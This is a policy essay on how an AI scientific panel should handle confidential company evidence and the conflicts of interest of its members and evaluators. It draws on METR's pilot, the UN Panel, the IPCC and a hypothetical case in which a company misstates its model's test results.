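The company should bear the burden of proof for each redaction. It would identify the passage, give one of the permitted reasons and explain what harm publication would cause. In METR's pilot with four companies, the burden was on METR to contest redactions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company approved which of its non-public information METR could include, and could redact or anonymise any of it. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because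 it depends on good relations with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

A time limit on the company's review prevents a dispute from lasting longer than the model is in use. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication. A panel might allow ten working days for a full report and two for an urgent warning. It would then publish everything the company had not objected to.

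The two sides will sometimes disagree about a redaction. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements beside the findings, which works when the dispute is about what a result means, but not when it is about whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. In those cases, the agreement should name a referee in advance, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and give the referee five working days to decide. The disputed paragraph would stay out until the referee decided, but the rest of the report would appear on time.

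Readers also need to know whether a redaction affects the conclusion. METR opens its reports with a statement on this, and SecureBio makes a similar promise. But in its four-company report, METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant. A panel could mark every redaction with its length and reason, then state whether the missing material weakens or strengthens the finding. The company could comment on that statement but not change it.

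Confidentiality should expire unless the company gives a new reason to extend it. Details of a security flaw could become public 90 days after the company learns of it, the period that Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers to fix a flaw. Two years might be enough for most training methods. Weapons knowledge and personal data need no expiry date, although someone should occasionally check that the information still belongs in those categories.

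METR's pilot also let any company leave silently before it had approved the use of its information. Charnock and colleagues say that an exit clause could encourage companies to take part but could also let them block bad findings. Under one option they describe, a company could block the findings, but the fact and date of the review would still be disclosed. This is too weak for a panel, because a company could leave on the day it saw the draft. A company should be free to stop sending new evidence, but the panel should announce that the company has left and keep the right to publish findings from the evidence it already has.

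The last clause covers dangers too urgent to wait for a report. Charnock and colleagues would take serious problems to the board before any government body. They suggest agreeing in advance which government body would receive a warning, what would trigger it and which details would still need redacting. When people could be hurt within days, a panel should be able to warn that body without going to the board first. The company could then start fixing the problem while a public authority warned those at risk.

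### When a court wants the files

A court can order people to hand over documents even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Capital One argued that it could withhold its consultant's report on the 2019 data breach because the consultant had prepared it for litigation. A federal court in Virginia disagreed in 2020, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of litigation. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

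This reasoning is a problem for a disclosure scheme, because a company that reports to a panel every quarter is clearly not doing so to prepare for a lawsuit. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily shows privileged legal advice to an outsider also loses the privilege against everyone else.

The agreement can reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators tell the company about any legal demand unless the law forbids it, and ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see the documents. A panel can also read the most sensitive documents on site instead of keeping copies. If the panel is a UN body, a 1946 convention makes its documents inviolable. These measures don't protect the company's own copies.

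A law could do more. Under a 2005 American law, the analysis a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation is mostly privileged, but the patient's medical record is not. A similar law for AI could protect the company's candid explanation of an incident and its answers to the panel, while still letting courts obtain the original logs. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would need those logs to prove its case.

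### Forty people from many countries

The UN Panel's 40 members come from at least 20 countries. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. The company may therefore need a licence before some members can look at a file, even if they read it on site.

Most of the Larch 3 record would probably raise no difficulty, because it describes what a model did and not how to build anything, but some attack code and biological methods might. The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the US government issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May it announced that it would rescind them. Information about nuclear weapon design is harder still, because American law treats most of it as classified no matter who produces it.

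Governments may also press their own citizens on a panel to reveal what they have read. This could happen in any country that has AI companies or wants them. One answer is to let companies and governments reject individual panel members. Charnock and colleagues note that in nuclear inspection, states must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a company or government could use an unrestricted veto to exclude its critics. It should have to give written reasons that concern a particular person and a particular file, and the panel should choose the replacement.

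If foreigners may not see some of the material, the panel would have to rely on a national AI institute to read it and answer the panel's questions. The panel should then name the institute in its report, because a government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may not be a neutral reader.

### Staff who know that something is missing

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has left a test off its list. California's whistleblower rules do not cover reports to a scientific panel. They might not protect even a report to the Attorney General, because leaving a test out of a voluntary submission may neither pose a serious danger nor breach SB 53. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, but mainly when they report to the company or to an authority.

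The agreement with the panel can fill some of this gap. The company would promise not to enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms against anyone who reports an omission to the panel in good faith. It should also promise not to take away that person's shares. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. Employees must be able to enforce these promises themselves, since otherwise only the panel could sue. If the company dismisses someone within a year of their report, it should have to prove that it had another reason.

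If an engineer tells the panel that a run from 17 March is missing, the panel can protect the engineer's identity by requesting the logs for ten dates, including that one. At a small company, managers may still guess who spoke.

Evaluators and panel members also need protection. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith testing and reporting within the agreed terms. They also want evaluators to be able to report serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer.

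### A public denial and a private result

Suppose Larch 3's maker releases the model on 2 April and announces that it is below the High threshold for hacking ability, which the company set at 50%. In May its staff test the released version with all safeguards on. The model solves 25 of the 32 tasks, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 89%. On 1 June a spokesperson repeats that the model is below High. A week later the panel finds the May result in the company's quarterly submission.

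Under a strict secrecy agreement, the panel cannot publish anything without the company's consent. It writes to the company, which replies that it is reviewing the tasks. In September the panel drafts its report, and the company deletes the sentence about the May test without showing that anything was removed. If the panel protests, the company can withdraw without giving a reason. A member who speaks out risks a lawsuit, and California's rules protect employees, not panel members. Meanwhile the company can truthfully tell customers that independent scientists receive its safety evidence, which leaves the public less well informed than if there were no panel.

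Under the terms proposed here, the panel contacts the company's senior safety officer on 8 June and asks for an answer within two working days. The company replies that three of the tasks had leaked onto the internet. The panel calculates that if it drops those tasks, and assumes the model had solved all three, the score is still 22 out of 29, or 76%. On 11 June the panel informs the board and the government body named in the agreement, because attackers can already use the model.

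The company now has until 22 June, ten working days after the panel first wrote, to strengthen its safeguards and correct its statement. If it does not, the panel publishes a short notice:

> In May, Larch 3 scored 78% on a test for which its maker had set a High threshold of 50%. The company's 1 June statement was incorrect.

The notice reveals no task, attack method or trade secret. It states only that Larch 3 crossed a threshold the company had set, not that the model is dangerous. If the company replies that it now thinks it set the threshold in the wrong place, the panel prints the reply under the notice.

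Publishing the notice tells attackers which model to try. But they can already test a public model themselves, and network defenders may be relying on the company's denial. The case for publishing could be weaker for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to prepare. The panel might then warn governments at once and delay the public notice, provided the company stops repeating the denial and restricts the model.

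### Would companies share less?

Companies can object that they will share less with a panel that has broad rights to publish, and some evidence supports them. METR writes that during the Hugging Face investigation it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies wide discretion to decline.

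The proposed terms give the panel a broad right to publish its conclusions but only a limited right to publish the evidence behind them. A company can therefore keep its training methods secret, but not the fact that its model failed a test.

METR's pilot is somewhat encouraging because all four companies took part without a right to approve the public report. METR says the process gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. But the companies could redact their own information and leave silently, so the pilot cannot show what they would have shared without those options.

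The objection is strongest for candid accounts of near misses, which a company could decide not to write down. A panel can offer more secrecy for these accounts, as the nuclear industry's institute does for its plant evaluations, and publish the lesson without the discussion behind it. The objection is weaker for test results, because a law can require them. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a draft EU rule that would let the European Commission's evaluations use model weights and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. If regulators can obtain the evidence anyway, a company gains less by withholding it from a panel.

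A panel that accepts secrecy in return for more files may still persuade a company in private to fix a problem. But it cannot correct a false public claim, and companies that make such claims would have the most to gain from the arrangement.

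## Conflict-of-interest terms for panels and evaluators

Good confidentiality terms help little if the public distrusts the people who read the files. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an assessor's judgement, or could reasonably appear to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can create one by commissioning and paying their own evaluators. An assessor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it in other ways.

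| Kind of independence | What it means | An assessor who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A harsh verdict would not cost the assessor income | A firm that needs the company to renew its contract |
| Career | A harsh verdict would not cost the assessor future jobs | An evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year |
| Access | The company cannot shut the assessor out because of a finding | A non-profit that tests models only when the company invites it |
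| Data | The assessor can reach the original records | An academic who has to use a file that the company prepared |
| Judgement | The assessor decides what the evidence shows, with no pressure and no prior commitment to one answer | A scientist who has built a reputation on predicting the result |

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the evaluator METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing, which "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

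Other evaluators are in the same position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Companies can also weaken an assessment by rushing it. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work.

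A professor with a permanent post and no industry grants can write whatever she likes about a company, but she may have no access to its unpublished evidence.

### How much sponsorship changes findings

The best evidence on financial conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It expressed the difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome.

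| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion that agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies did. This gap is much smaller than the one between reviews of passive smoking by authors with and without tobacco ties. One possible reason is that a trial has to measure something, while the author of a review has more freedom to choose and interpret evidence.

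The industry-sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and did better on blinding, so readers could not have corrected for the bias by ignoring badly run studies. The last row of the table suggests that some of the bias arises when authors interpret their results, which is a reason to keep sponsors out of the drafting.

These ratios do not prove that funding changed the findings, because companies may sponsor trials of products that already look promising or compare their products with weak alternatives.

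The figures are also hard to apply to AI. A drug company often designs, runs and analyses the trials it pays for, whereas an outside AI evaluator usually designs its own tests. Most of those tests look for dangers, so the closest comparison is with the drug-trial results on harms. The confidence interval for those results is so wide that sponsorship could make reassuring results either more or less common. It is also unclear which results favour an AI company, since an alarming one can make its model look powerful. But AI evaluators depend on a handful of companies for repeat work, which could make the pressure on them stronger than in medicine. The Belfer Center's collection of 449 evaluation reports might support a similar comparison for AI if someone recorded who paid for each report.

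### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published its minimum conditions for embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge. Five of them concern conflicts of interest:

- no frontier AI company may own or govern the evaluator;
- the evaluator may not have other significant commercial business with these companies;
- it may not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings;
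- it keeps full editorial control;
- it discloses and mitigates any other potential conflicts.

The Forum also wants funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering report. It points to a fuller standard, AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. NPR describes AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions, with a list of questions about the terms of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio made its disclosure about GPT-6 Astra by answering these questions. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so readers could see how far short the four days fell.

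Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because another part of its business works with Anthropic to promote AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture referred it to those press releases and Anthropic did not respond. Accenture could separate the two teams, but the same shareholders would still profit from both.

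The Forum's members also have an interest here. Its chair works for Transluce, and staff of METR and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity. All three organisations evaluate frontier models, and a rule against other business would exclude many large consulting firms that might compete with them. The rule is still a good one, but a body that neither sells nor performs evaluations should decide who meets it.

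The conditions are harder to apply to ties that involve no contract between the evaluator and the company.

Free computing credits are the most common case. METR's credits for the Hugging Face investigation did not depend on what it found, so they did not break the rule on payment, but a company can offer less next time. If evaluators had to buy their own computing, only rich ones could run large investigations. It would be better for the contract to fix the amount of credits before the work starts, bar the company from withdrawing them, and limit their use to the agreed tests. The evaluator should also publish the value of the credits.

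Suppose an evaluator's husband holds $3 million of shares in the maker of Larch 3. The rules on ownership and business apply to organisations, so only the general duty to disclose and mitigate covers her. Disclosure is not enough, because a small rise in the share price could be worth more to the couple than her salary. She should not assess the company or its closest rivals, since bad news about the rivals could also make the shares more valuable.

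A donor's investments create a weaker tie. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. That does not show he has influenced any evaluator, and a donor who funds AI safety may care more about safety than about returns. But an evaluator that got 40% of its budget from one investor would have a reason to avoid upsetting that person, whatever the investor wants. The Forum's letter does not mention donors. A sensible rule would require evaluators to name large donors and their known stakes in AI companies, and limit how much of the budget any one donor provides.

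Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. A researcher who left a company two years ago may know where to look for problems, but may also still own its shares and have friends there. The shares are easier to deal with, because the researcher can sell them or not work on that company's evaluation. METR has disclosed that some staff and collaborators on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It said it had recently adopted a conflict policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". The disclosure is honest, but readers cannot tell how METR strikes that balance unless it publishes its decisions under the policy.

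### The dispute over the UN Panel

Members of the UN Panel must disclose their interests, but there are few public rules for handling those disclosures. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, both when nominated and throughout their service. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, wording that the final text dropped. The final text neither requires anyone to publish the declarations nor specifies when a member must step aside.

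Governments left these gaps partly because they could not agree. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart each have an assembly of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

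In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues, at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the Panel for failing to show that it was independent. The Panel's report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that the researchers describe as rooted in technology wealth. But it gave no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. The resolution calls for contributions "that are made public", and a list of names is probably not enough to meet this requirement. Tucker and colleagues added that the missing information is not evidence of capture. They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

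Their article also raised the issue of independence from governments. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February, Ukraine expressed concern about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

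On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation concerns people who funded the companies, not payments from the companies. Whether such a tie matters depends on who received the money, how much it was, whether the donor still has a stake in the company, and which parts of the Panel's work the member took part in. Published declarations would let readers check much of this. The "conflicts" in the headline could simply mean that members had declared interests, as the resolution requires, or it could mean that someone had broken a rule.

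The United Nations' *FAQ* gives the UN's general answer to doubts about the Panel's independence: members have a duty of disclosure, the Panel is not subject to UN review, and the secretariat does not direct the members' scientific work. These terms protect against interference by UN officials. They do much less about members' own ties, because readers have to trust that someone has read the declarations and acted on them.

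The published work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is only weak evidence of whether its members have conflicts of interest. Four days before the Byline Times article, the Panel concluded in a brief that the Hugging Face breach showed that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. That conclusion was unwelcome to OpenAI, but one critical brief cannot show that no member has a conflict, and a member with a stake in a rival company might even welcome it.

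The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* identifies Panel member Joelle Barral as an executive at Google DeepMind, a tie nobody concealed. The Panel's rules permit this, and the resolution would even allow two members from the same company. Her experience could help the Panel a great deal. But if companies began to send the Panel confidential files, she would need to avoid reading Google's and probably its rivals'. The resolution has no rule for either case.

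She probably could not sit on the EU's scientific panel, because the European Commission (2025) wants the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

| Body | Can current company staff serve? | Who sees members' declarations? | What happens if there is a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Yes | The resolution does not require publication | The resolution does not specify |
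| EU scientific panel | Experts should be independent of AI providers | The public | The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules |
| IPCC | Yes | Reviewers within the IPCC, in confidence | The author resolves it or leaves, with rare exceptions |

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy distinguishes a conflict from a bias. A scientist who strongly believes something but does not stand to gain from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with such beliefs by choosing authors with a range of views. This distinction would help the UN Panel respond to Tucker and colleagues, who complain that the emphasis on catastrophic risk in its first report matches the research interests of some prominent members. The IPCC's standard would call for a better balance of authors rather than recusal.

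The IPCC can keep an author who has a conflict of interest if the author can make a unique contribution and the conflict is manageable. It must then publicly disclose the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. But most declarations stay confidential, and governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so the IPCC is only a partial model for an AI panel.

### What each remedy would cost

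Publishing declarations is the easiest remedy, and Europe's drug regulator already does so in a searchable database. The main drawback is that a full declaration can reveal a family's finances, which may put off good candidates. The panel could publish the names of companies and broad ranges of value, and keep exact amounts and relatives' names confidential. Declarations should also cover the funders of any organisation that a member runs. On the UN Panel, for example, Bengio is co-president of the research organisation LawZero and Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. A form that covered only salaries and shares would miss grants to organisations like these.

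Declaring a conflict to readers does not remove it, so the panel also needs recusal, where members with a conflict take no part in the decision. But the panel then loses those members' expertise. Suppose eight of a panel's 40 members understand how companies train frontier models, and five of those eight have ties to the maker of Larch 3. Recusal would leave three people to explain the company's training records to the other 32. The five could still answer written questions, as long as they did not see the draft or vote, and the panel published their answers along with their ties.

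Pooled funding makes it harder for a donor to influence a particular report. Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common fund instead of earmarking donations. But a pool of voluntary donations shrinks when an annoyed donor leaves. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, and a rate of 0.1% on companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. Kalkar and colleagues also want to collect money in a fund and pay qualified evaluators from it, so that funders don't pay evaluators directly. However, a levy needs a law, and whoever controls the fund can withhold money from a panel that embarrasses the government.

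There is good evidence for having a third party assign evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned a random auditor paid from a central fund. Other staff rechecked some of these auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

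Random assignment would be harder for AI because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, campaigns for independent verification. A panel would have to draw from the few groups qualified for each subject, because a draw from the whole list could send biologists to examine network monitoring. A newly assigned group might also need weeks to learn a company's systems.

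Licensing is a weaker alternative. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate organisations that demonstrate their expertise and independence. It does not require AI companies to use one. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. Licensing can keep out unqualified evaluators, but if companies choose from the list, they can still pick the most lenient one.

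Cooling-off periods address career ties by making people wait before moving between a company and its evaluator. An engineer who leaves a company might have to wait a year before assessing it, but by then the engineer's knowledge could be two models out of date. A wait before moving from an evaluator to a company is harder to enforce because California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The company could instead promise not to hire anyone who had assessed it during the past year, but evaluators would then find it harder to recruit, because some staff are attracted partly by the prospect of a later job at an AI company.

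Fixed terms stop people from growing too close to the companies they assess, but a member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever makes the appointment. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested renewable two-year terms in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, but the General Assembly chose three years. A single non-renewable term would better protect members' judgement, but the panel would lose them just as they had learned the work. The UN appointed all 40 members in the same month, so it would also need to stagger their successors' terms to avoid replacing everyone at once.

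### Can a panel find enough experts without ties?

The most common objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most people who understand frontier models. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Charnock and colleagues also oppose excluding everyone with past ties.

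Others would accept that drawback. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) argues that the EU's panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

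The objection is strong against a ban on past ties but much weaker against a ban on current ones, because many people who understand these models have left the companies or never worked for them, and any who hold shares can sell them. Morse and colleagues likewise would have barred current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, along with consultants who earn significant income from either, but would have allowed former employees. They would also have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20.

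A panel that receives confidential files could divide the work in the same way. A current employee of another AI company could explain in general terms why a cap on tokens lowers scores in an intrusion test, without seeing Larch 3's records. A former employee of Larch 3's maker who had sold all shares in the company could read the records and help interpret them. Only members who have never worked for the company and have no stake in it or its rivals should decide whether the run of 17 March crossed the company's threshold.
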